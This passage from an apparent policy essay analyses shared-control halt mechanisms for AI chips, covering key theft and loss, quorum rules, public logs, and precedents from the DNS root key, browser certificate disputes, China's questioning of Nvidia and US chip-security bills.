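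A lax authority could be removed only if trust in it expired. If the custodian that signs everyday licences needed new approval from the keyholders every three months, the keyholders could remove it by withholding approval, and chip owners could not prevent this by blocking messages. The chip would need a reliable clock, which flexHEG designs include but Petrie's security blocks do not. If the keyholders failed to assemble, an honest custodian would lose its authority too, and the chips would stop.

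### Stolen and destroyed keys

The table shows what happens if the chips' public keys are fixed and something goes wrong with the matching private key.

| Halt design | A thief copies the key | Every copy is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop orders only | The thief can stop chips | Nobody can order a halt |
| Operating licences only | The thief can keep forbidden chips running | All chips stop permanently when their allowances run out |
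| Both, with one key | The thief can do either | All chips stop permanently when their allowances run out |
| Both, with separate keys | The thief can do one or the other, depending on the key | Without the licence key, all chips eventually stop; without the stop key, the authority can still refuse licences |

A state far behind in AI might deliberately destroy a licence key to stop every licensed chip in the world for good. The encrypted backups that Petrie recommends would help, but how the custodian makes them matters a great deal. Suppose that, over the chips' lifetime, each storage site has a 5% chance of a fire that destroys its contents and a 1% chance of a theft. With complete copies at three sites, the chance of losing them all is about 0.01%, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is 3%. If the custodian instead splits the key so that any two of the three sites can rebuild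 it, the chance of losing the key is 0.7% and the chance that thieves can rebuild it is 0.03%. Encrypting complete copies helps too, but then the custodian has to protect the key that decrypts them.

If the designers split a million chips into 20 batches with separate keys, as Petrie suggests, a thief with one key could affect 50,000 chips. If the keys are fixed, the only complete remedy would be to find those chips and replace or guard them, which is much more feasible for 50,000 than for a million. Splitting the chips into batches helps only if the custodian stores the keys separately, because otherwise an intruder like DigiNotar's, who took over every certificate server, could use all 20.

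The choice of batches is partly political. If each country's chips formed one batch, a stolen halt key could stop one country's computing without affecting its rivals'. Mixing countries within each batch would make such a theft less useful as a weapon, but inspectors would have to look for the affected chips all over the world.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Backups and batch keys are little help if the signature algorithm fails. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards,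 which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported on 6 December that the statement strongly suggests cryptography is not about to collapse.

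Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. In it, the agency tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including signatures based on smaller elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured larger curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom officials had briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA.

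*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026), published the day after the advisory, announced a March 2027 deadline for CA keys that use P-256, which makes Valsorda's reading look stronger. Chrome will still accept CA keys that use 2048-bit RSA, so Garrett suspects in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. But nobody outside a small group knows by how much. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), no public paper had explained the problem as of 4 December.

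Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the signature family that includes P-256. If the chips used a 256-bit curve and the attack proved practical, anyone who could afford it could calculate the private key from the public key in every chip and bypass the keyholders.

The web can respond to such a discovery in months. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts about one in four unexpired certificates under an affected CA, but nearly all will expire before Chrome's deadline, so most website owners will get a safe replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a hardware change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older AI chips from frontier AI development. Swapping one signature circuit for another should need less design work than the changes they considered, but the old chips would still exist and still accept forged licences.

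Owners of other security hardware already have this problem. Trusted platform modules are small chips that store a computer's own keys, and Garrett points out that most of those more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. Garrett thinks it might still be sensible to keep using them. Physically extracting a key from one costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, so a mathematical attack that cost more would not make matters worse. That reasoning does not apply to a halt key, which might control a million chips and be worth many millions of dollars to an attacker.

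Designers cannot solve the problem by hardwiring a post-quantum algorithm into the chip instead. In the same week, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, including ML-DSA, the main one for signatures. Valsorda considers the result purely theoretical, and the joint statement treats it as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. But Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In its advisory, the NSA stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength, and told operators to decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch.

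Dalrymple recommended in February 2025 that flexHEG chips include post-quantum hardware, because they might need it within their lifetime. Petrie proposes that different blocks on a chip use different algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones. A chip works only if nearly all of its blocks do, so an attacker who could forge licences for half of the blocks would still have to defeat the other half physically. The drawback is that each algorithm needs its own key, and losing any one key would disable the chip.

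Chips should require a signature under every algorithm before acting on a stop order. If a single block could halt the chip after receiving a valid order, an attacker would only have to forge a signature for the weakest algorithm.

Petrie also describes a block that needs no cryptography. The factory gives it 10,000 secret random bits, and the authority keeps a copy. To renew a licence, the authority must supply 50 of these bits, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, enough for five years of monthly renewals, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which would take around a year at one attempt per second. No mathematical discovery can break this block, but it is a poor choice if custodians may need to be replaced, because a dismissed custodian might keep a copy of the secrets.

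### A quorum to change the quorum

Dalrymple proposed that the chips' rules include a "quorum to change the quorum", so that the people in charge could add or remove members without making new chips. A system could begin under one government or a few and later admit more. The table shows how this would work with seven keyholders.

| Signatures needed to change the list | Captured members needed to take over | Captured or missing members that the rest can replace |
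|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | Up to 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | Up to 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | None |

Suppose one power gains control of four of the seven governments. If four signatures can change the list, it can expel the other three and keep control for as long as the chips last. If changing the list takes five signatures, the four can still misuse any power an ordinary majority has, but they cannot make their control permanent. The three honest members cannot remove them either. A rule that let three members do so would also let any three dishonest members seize the system.

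A missing minority is easier to deal with. If two governments collapsed or lost their keys, the other five could replace them. If three were missing, the list could not be changed, but the remaining four could still approve licences and halts if ordinary decisions needed only four signatures. Under the flexHEG rule that every approver must sign a change, one missing approver blocks every change, including its own replacement. For seven keyholders, requiring four signatures for ordinary decisions and five for changing the list seems a reasonable choice. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest requiring more signatures for large changes than for small ones.

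Stolen keys need another safeguard, because the rightful keyholders still have copies. Chips could wait 30 days before acting on a new list, as resolvers do with a new root key, and any three keyholders could cancel the change within that time. Two members voted out by the other five would be too few to cancel their removal, but the rightful holders could cancel a change made by a thief who had copied five keys. As with the root key, this would fail for an owner's chips if the owner worked with the thief and kept the cancellation from reaching them.

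A system that starts under one government also depends on that government to sign away its own control, which it might promise to do and then delay. The first version of the rules could set a date after which that government's signature alone no longer counted, if the chips could enforce a rule that nobody could repeal.

### Limits that nobody can lift

Dalrymple wanted updates to be able to permanently restrict future policies, so that governments could make credible promises about what they would never do with the chips. Such a limit would bind even a captured majority. Limits are easy to enforce on things a chip can count, such as the number of signatures on an order or the length of a halt. Other countries would most want a promise that nobody will use the rules against a particular state. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could express this precisely enough for a chip to check. For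 example, a rule that slowed one model of chip might look neutral even if only one country used that model.

They consider a simpler limit more feasible, a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Designers could get this effect by making updates optional, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. A captured majority could not impose new restrictions, but it could loosen the rules, and no later majority could tighten them again. A missing minority would leave the existing rules in place, and those rules might be very strict, since a ratchet has to start from strict rules to be of much use.

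Aarne and Petrie can imagine governments accepting this after a major AI accident, when large computations might be banned until somebody showed they were safe. Even then, a ratchet would become less effective as AI methods improve, because a computation that was once too small to be dangerous may become dangerous, and the chips would still have to allow it.

Another permanent limit is a minimum of computing that no authority can switch off, such as the baseline ruleset for chips whose licences have expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. This minimum would do the most to reduce the harm from a failed authority, because a captured majority could stop large AI projects but not small ones. If too few keyholders remained to sign licences, the chips would still be worth something. States might also accept majority voting more readily, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that major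 states would risk being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

Setting the minimum is difficult. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the chip run at reduced speed, but warn that a generous minimum would make a halt ineffective, while a very low one would be almost the same as none. Limiting each chip's speed is also not enough. If every chip kept 1% of its speed, 100,000 chips would have the combined computing power of 1,000 unrestricted ones, which might be enough to run a dangerous model. The limit must also cover how many chips can work together and how quickly they can exchange data. Early flexHEG chips probably could not enforce such a minimum reliably.

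### What a public log could show

Removing a failed authority also depends on noticing the failure. Public certificate logs exposed Symantec's mistakes, and halt keyholders could publish their stop orders and licences in the same way. If a million chips renewed seven-day licences every three and a half days, a log with one entry per renewal would grow by about two million entries a week, which a modern database could easily handle. The log would show whether a custodian had licensed chips that should have stopped or signed orders beyond its powers.

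A thief would not voluntarily log forged licences, so chips could demand a signed receipt from a log, as some browsers do. The log could publish the entry up to a day later, so that logging an emergency stop order would not warn uncooperative owners in advance. But a log operator that refused to issue receipts could then stop every chip that needed a licence. To prevent that, chips would need to accept receipts from any of several logs in different countries, though a thief would then need the help of only one of them.

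Refusals would be harder to see, because an authority halts licensed chips by not signing, which leaves nothing to publish. The rules could require it to sign and log an answer to every request, including refused ones, so owners could complain about requests that got no answer. It is also hard to prove that a custodian has not signed something in secret. Petrie and Aarne think this would take evidence from every device that contains the private key, and a stolen copy might be in a device that nobody knows about.

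The chips' records could help fill this gap. Petrie suggests that security blocks could keep a signed record of the computations they have allowed. If inspectors found that a chip had done more work than its logged licences permitted, they would have good evidence of a forged or secret licence. But they could check only the chips they could find, and the chips most likely to run on forged licences would be in secret data centres.

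A complete public log would also reveal how many chips each company and military laboratory was running, and when. Petrie and Aarne discuss similar concerns about records of AI workloads. They suggest keeping such records on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident, or giving regulators access after a delay. Halt keyholders could publish stop orders in full but only hashes of licences, and let inspectors from the member states check the hashes against the originals. Outsiders would then have to rely on the inspectors to judge whether the licences were proper. Even an open log would not show whether the evidence for a halt was good, or whether somebody had threatened the people who signed the order.

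## Can one government seize, block or leave a shared arrangement?

The United States could probably seize the DNS root, because both sites that hold the root key and both organisations that sign for the root zone are there. Foreign keyholders could publicise a seizure but not prevent it. Other governments have tried to influence such systems from outside. Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's domains, and the European Union passed a law that limits browser makers' freedom to reject certain certificates. A government can also leave a shared system if it has a replacement. For AI chips, the replacement would be other AI chips, which very few countries could make themselves.

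### Who should sign the root?

Nobody signed the root zone before 2010, partly because governments and engineers disagreed about who should do it. The US Department of Commerce then had to approve every change to the zone, including changes that other countries requested for their own domains. Giving an American organisation the root key as well would have added to a power that many governments already resented.

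In 2007 internet policy academics Brenden Kuerbis and Milton Mueller proposed taking governments out of root signing. The Internet Governance Project's *A proposal for signing the root* describes several non-governmental operators, each with its own root key. Each would sign a copy of the root zone, and the zone's maintainer would merge the copies into one file that a resolver could check with any of the keys.

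An operator that altered its copy could misdirect every resolver that trusted its key, so the plan relied on the maintainer to compare the copies before publishing them. One reader objected that the operators would have little choice but to sign whatever the maintainer sent. Another, Thierry Moreau, thought the maintainer should publish any disagreement instead of settling it, because settling disputes would give it authority over the operators. Under Moreau's version, a government that seized one operator's key could not hide the result, and resolvers could switch to a different key. However, people in different countries might get different answers for a disputed domain.

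VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) kept a single root key but divided control of it among the 12 organisations that run the root servers. Any five could activate the hardware security module (HSM), which would be at VeriSign's site in Mountain View, California. They would meet there once a year and sign 12 lists of keys, each valid for a month. VeriSign argued that the operators were competent and had no stake in the contents of the root zone. Three of the 12 operators were based outside the United States.

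The Internet Governance Project replied that five was too low. It counted 13 root servers, two of which VeriSign ran, and found that ten were legally American and that the US government had substantial influence over six. It wanted a quorum above six, and preferably above the number based in the United States. Counted by organisation, with nine American members out of 12, the choices looked like this:

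| Quorum | Could the nine American operators sign alone? | Refusals needed to block | Could the three foreign operators block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | Yes | 8 | No |
| 7 of 12 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 10 of 12 | No | 3 | Yes |

A quorum of ten would have given the foreign operators a veto, but it would also have given one to the three American operators that were government bodies (NASA, the Defense Department and the Army). Because nine members were in one country, any quorum would have let the Americans sign alone, block everyone else, or both. This supports the Internet Governance Project's suggestion that a different group of organisations might be better.

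VeriSign's plan would have made a seizure harder by letting selected operators keep copies of the device containing the key, if they could store them securely. Every copy would have required the same quorum. A copy in Europe or Japan would have let the operators continue signing if American authorities had taken the one in California.

The arrangement that began in July 2010 was more cautious. ICANN got the root key, Verisign got the zone-signing key, and the Commerce Department continued to approve changes. Foreigners took part as individual volunteers, with keys to deposit boxes in American buildings. The root therefore had credible witnesses from many countries, but no foreign organisation got a copy of its key.

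### What American jurisdiction still allows

The Commerce Department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role. Four American states sued to stop the change, but a federal judge refused their request, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016. No government has approved changes to the root zone since then. ICANN's bylaws now let groups that represent domain registries, internet users, governments and others remove its directors.

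Even without the contract, American courts can give orders to ICANN, a Californian non-profit, and Verisign, a company in Virginia, and both must obey American sanctions law. In *Weinstein v. Iran*, people who had won damages against Iran over terrorist attacks asked a court to give them control of .ir, Iran's top-level domain. A federal appeals court refused in August 2016, largely because the transfer would have harmed the many other people who depend on the domain name system. Iran's control of .ir therefore depended on American judges, and Congress could change the law they applied.

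To delete a country's domain, the American government could order Verisign to remove the entry and sign the altered zone with the zone-signing key. It wouldn't need the root key, and the Crypto Officers could not prevent it.

If the US government wanted the root key itself, its agents could take the HSMs from either site and drill open the deposit boxes that hold the Crypto Officers' cards. The cards' PIN is public. Only one of the 14 active officers is American, but all 14 boxes are in the United States. The government could also keep most of the officers out of the country by refusing them visas.

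The officers could still make a seizure hard to hide. A court might order ICANN's staff to say nothing, but officers would probably notice drilled locks or unfamiliar seal numbers at the next ceremony. Resolver operators and software makers in other countries could then install a different trust anchor and get the root zone from elsewhere. This would take months and could split the internet's directory in two. An American government that abused the root would lose much of its influence over it, and that risk probably protects the root better than the deposit boxes do.

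Owners of AI chips would not have this remedy, because a halt mechanism is meant to prevent the owner from choosing a different key. Foreign keyholders who could only report a seizure would therefore be much less useful for a halt key than for the root key. If seven governments each kept a signing device at home, as suggested earlier, a host government that seized the device on its territory would get only one of the four signatures it needed.

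### Ukraine's request to cut off Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily, and helping to cancel certificates for websites that used them. He also asked it to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. He hoped these measures would stop Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information under other domains. He separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

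ICANN refused two days later. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes the reply from ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, who wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and would stay neutral "regardless of the provocations". Marby said that ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised people within a country, and that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system. *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (Peregrine, 2022) passes on a message in which David Olive, a senior vice president, gave ICANN's community leaders the same explanation. RIPE NCC said that wars should not affect people's means of communication. The Internet Society's chief executive wrote that unplugging another country is as wrong as a government unplugging its own.

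ICANN was probably right to refuse. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to create its own national copy of the domain name system, so many Russians might have kept seeing state websites under .ru while everyone outside the country lost access to all Russian sites, including those of the government's critics. But refusing was also fairly easy because Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and an order from the US government would have been much harder to refuse.

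The custodian of a halt key could not use ICANN's defence that its job is to make the internet work, because a halt key exists to make computers stop. Keyholders also could not insist that the request come from the country concerned, because a country with a dangerous AI project may be the least likely to ask for a halt. They would need a written limit on the purposes of a halt, so that they could refuse an order whose real aim was to punish an aggressor. The limit would be hardest to respect in a case like Ukraine's, where most of the keyholders might sympathise with the request. Russia's military was also using computers to fight the war, so some governments would surely have argued that its AI chips were dangerous.

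### Europe's law on browser certificates

A government can also try to stop others from removing an authority it supports. The clearest example is Article 45 of the EU's revised eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and trust services. The article deals with qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs, which identify a website's owner as well as its public key. National supervisors in the EU decide which companies may issue them. The EU created these certificates in 2014, but browser makers gave them little or no special treatment. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them.

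Browser makers and security researchers feared that the law would take away browsers' power to distrust a certificate authority (CA). Any trusted CA can normally vouch for any website, so if browsers had to accept every CA that a member state approved, one dishonest or careless state could expose people throughout the EU, and probably beyond it, to interception. Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU’s eIDAS regulations* reports Mozilla's warning that the change could make state surveillance easier. The *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023), published by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, objected that browsers might have to accept root certificates below established security standards. Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the text ambiguous and noted that browsers' own requirements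 for CAs were in some respects stricter than the law's.

Supporters of the law argued that an ordinary certificate doesn't show who runs a website. A criminal can get a valid certificate for a convincing imitation of a bank's address, and the browser will show no warning. A certificate with a verified legal name could help people notice the fraud. Supporters also disliked that a few American companies could decide which European CAs were acceptable, a fair complaint given how those companies judge CAs.

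The argument became bitter. ESD (2023), a group of European trust-service experts, defended the EU negotiators' compromise and pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker among the ten companies behind the industry statement, and that Firefox had only 3% of the market. But Firefox's market share has no bearing on whether Mozilla was right, and Google had raised similar concerns separately. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) found that some supporters had dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

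The law in force since May 2024 requires browsers to recognise the certificates and show the owner's identity clearly (Better Regulation, *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication*, 2024). Another clause, quoted in *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023), bars any "mandatory requirements other than the requirements laid down" in the law. Critics worried that this would stop browsers from adding new security rules, as they had done when they began to require public logging.

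Browser makers did get an emergency exception. Under Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), they may take precautions against particular certificates if they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. They must then report their reasons to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the issuer keep its approved status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

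This exception would have covered DigiNotar, since attackers were using a false certificate. It fits Entrust and Hungary's Netlock much less well, because Google dropped both for a long series of smaller failures. In such cases, a browser maker might have to wait for a failure to cause a breach, or persuade a national supervisor to act against a domestic company.

The effect depends on how browsers separate identity from encryption. In the introduction to its technical rules, the European Commission says the certificates do not affect browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they consider most appropriate. A browser could therefore require an ordinary certificate from a CA in its own root store to secure the connection and use a European one only to display the owner's name. A corrupt issuer could then make a browser show a false name but could not intercept traffic. These technical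 rules apply from 6 January 2027, according to *eIDAS*, a guide from the identity company iGrant.io, so no one has yet seen how browser makers and supervisors will handle a disagreement.

A government could use the same approach to protect a discredited halt authority. If a manufacturer controlled which keys its chips accepted, any state with a large enough market could make continued trust in its own key a condition of sale. This is another reason to give the keyholders joint control over which keys chips accept, since no single company could then comply with such a law. A state could still forbid data centres on its territory to install the change. Petrie's licensed chips would then stop if the remaining keyholders refused to renew the chips' licences, but chips that only obeyed stop orders would keep running.

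### Certificates that states made for themselves

Kazakhstan tried to bypass the browsers' lists. In July 2019, internet providers in its capital began telling customers to install a government root certificate on their devices. Once installed, the certificate let the state decrypt connections to selected sites, read them and re-encrypt them without causing a warning. The government stopped in August and called it a test. Later that month, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020 with a new certificate, which the same three companies and Microsoft blocked within weeks.

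Browsers normally trust any extra CA that a user installs. The browser companies made an exception because people had installed this one under pressure and because its purpose was surveillance. They could act quickly and successfully because almost everybody in Kazakhstan used a foreign browser.

Russia had a stronger position and a better justification. After the 2022 invasion, sanctions led several foreign CAs to stop serving some Russian customers, so banks and government sites could not renew their certificates. The Russian digital ministry set up a national CA to replace them. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accepted its certificates from the start. The major foreign browsers did not add it to their lists of trusted CAs, so users of those browsers had to install the root certificate themselves or see warnings on sites that had switched.

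A state that controls a national CA could use it to intercept traffic, and Russians who install the root certificate take that risk. But the Russian CA did keep sites working, because millions of people already used domestic browsers. Cutting Russian sites off from foreign CAs also gave their visitors a new reason to trust a state-run one. A halt authority that excluded a country from the shared arrangement might similarly push that country's data centres towards chips that only its own government could stop.

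### Beijing questions Nvidia

China has already shown how it might respond to a foreign off-switch. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

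The evidence was thin. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. The experts' claim was about what Nvidia could build, but Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) described the regulator as asserting that such technology was already in the H20. Neither report mentions a technical test that found it.

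Nvidia denied the charge in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It also argued that nobody should build an off-switch into chips, because the switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It listed machines that contain its processors, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

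Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip announced in 1993. The government planned to keep a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen to calls, but researchers found serious flaws and few people wanted to buy it. The comparison is good commercially, since customers avoided a product that a government could secretly use against them. It is weaker technically, because a chip that only checks licences, unlike Clipper, need not reveal its owner's data. A quorum and separate keys for each batch of chips would also reduce the danger of a single point of failure, though they would not remove it.

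Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument and already has some of the power it warns about. Because Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, it could probably write an update that restricted them, although owners could refuse to install it. A Chinese buyer might reasonably ask what would happen if Washington ordered Nvidia to make that update a condition of support.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese officials had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. The officials may have wanted to help Chinese chip makers as much as to avoid a backdoor. Either way, suspicion of remote control alone gave them a public reason to steer customers away from the chip.

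### What Congress is proposing

The American bills that worried Beijing are about locating chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said the act would probably join two other chip bills in the Senate's annual defence package.

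Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the three bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that day that computers containing the company's chips "are being smuggled" into China. The next day Congress had still not released the defence package, though Faisal expected it to do so soon.

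Supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether it leads towards an off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would also tell the Commerce Department to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including a kill switch. Both can be right, because Congress could order a study of a kill switch without requiring one. But a foreign government deciding whether to depend on American chips for the next five years would consider the study as well as the clause.

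Chip makers' public statements about what is possible have also been unreliable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

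On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Monitoring a chip is very different from stopping it, but in 2025 Nvidia had contrasted hardware controls with optional software, and the software is no longer optional for these companies.

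### Would shared control be easier to accept?

Supporters of shared control think governments might accept an off-switch run by a group, even if they would refuse one run by Washington. Aarne and Petrie designed their system of approvers so that no state or bloc could change the rules alone. China might tolerate an off-switch in its own data centres if American data centres had the same one and China's signature counted as much as America's. Ansari also thought sharing control might soften the political objection to remote disablement.

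That seems plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The treaty drafts that include off-switches come from researchers, and no government is publicly known to have offered others a share of control over its own AI chips. China's objections in 2025 were to an American mechanism, so they are not evidence of how it would respond to a reciprocal one. The United States might be more reluctant than China, since it could lose the use of a larger number of advanced chips.

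Sharing the halt key would also not prove that it was the only one. An American company could give seven governments equal shares of the official key and secretly build in a second key for the US government. Buyers would need to inspect the chip's design and take apart randomly chosen samples to check that the factory had followed it. They would also need a safeguard to stop the manufacturer from using its firmware key to override the governments' quorum.

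### Could buyers choose other chips?

Customers who disliked the mechanism would look for chips without it. CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that broad export restrictions increase demand for Chinese alternatives. How many switched would depend on how much performance they had to give up.

Suppose a company can buy either a controlled chip or, for the same price, an uncontrolled one that does 60% as much work. In five years, the uncontrolled chip would do as much work as the controlled chip does in three. The company would be better off with the controlled chip unless it expected halts to total more than two of the five years. An army would reason differently, because it could not accept even a small risk that its computers would stop during a war. The same is true of a government planning a secret AI project that the agreement forbids.

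A country might therefore use controlled chips in its hospitals and businesses and keep uncontrolled ones for its most sensitive work. A halt would then stop the harmless computers first and might miss the project that prompted it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover uncontrolled chips too, through inspections or limits on who could make them.

For now, the alternatives are limited. Many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products despite their government's advice, as the smuggling shows. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, although it has told investors to expect nothing from that market. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the machines needed to produce the best chips. If those countries and the main chip-making ones, Taiwan and South Korea, all required the mechanism, most buyers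 would struggle to avoid it in new chips.

American policy is strengthening that dominance but making it less useful. Faisal describes the MATCH Act, one of the three bills, as restricting sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. This would slow China's progress towards its own advanced chips. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. A country that cannot buy the chips has no reason to accept an off-switch in them and a strong reason to build its own. If the United States wanted China to accept shared control, access to better chips would be one of the most attractive offers it could make.

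A country whose chips obeyed only stop orders could leave by disconnecting them from the network. Licensed chips would stop within days or weeks of its departure unless the remaining members kept signing for them. That would discourage members from leaving and cautious governments from joining. An agreement could soften this by promising a departing state licences for a fixed notice period, perhaps six months, during which inspectors stayed in its data centres. The other members would need to be able to cancel the promise if the state used those months to do what the agreement forbade.
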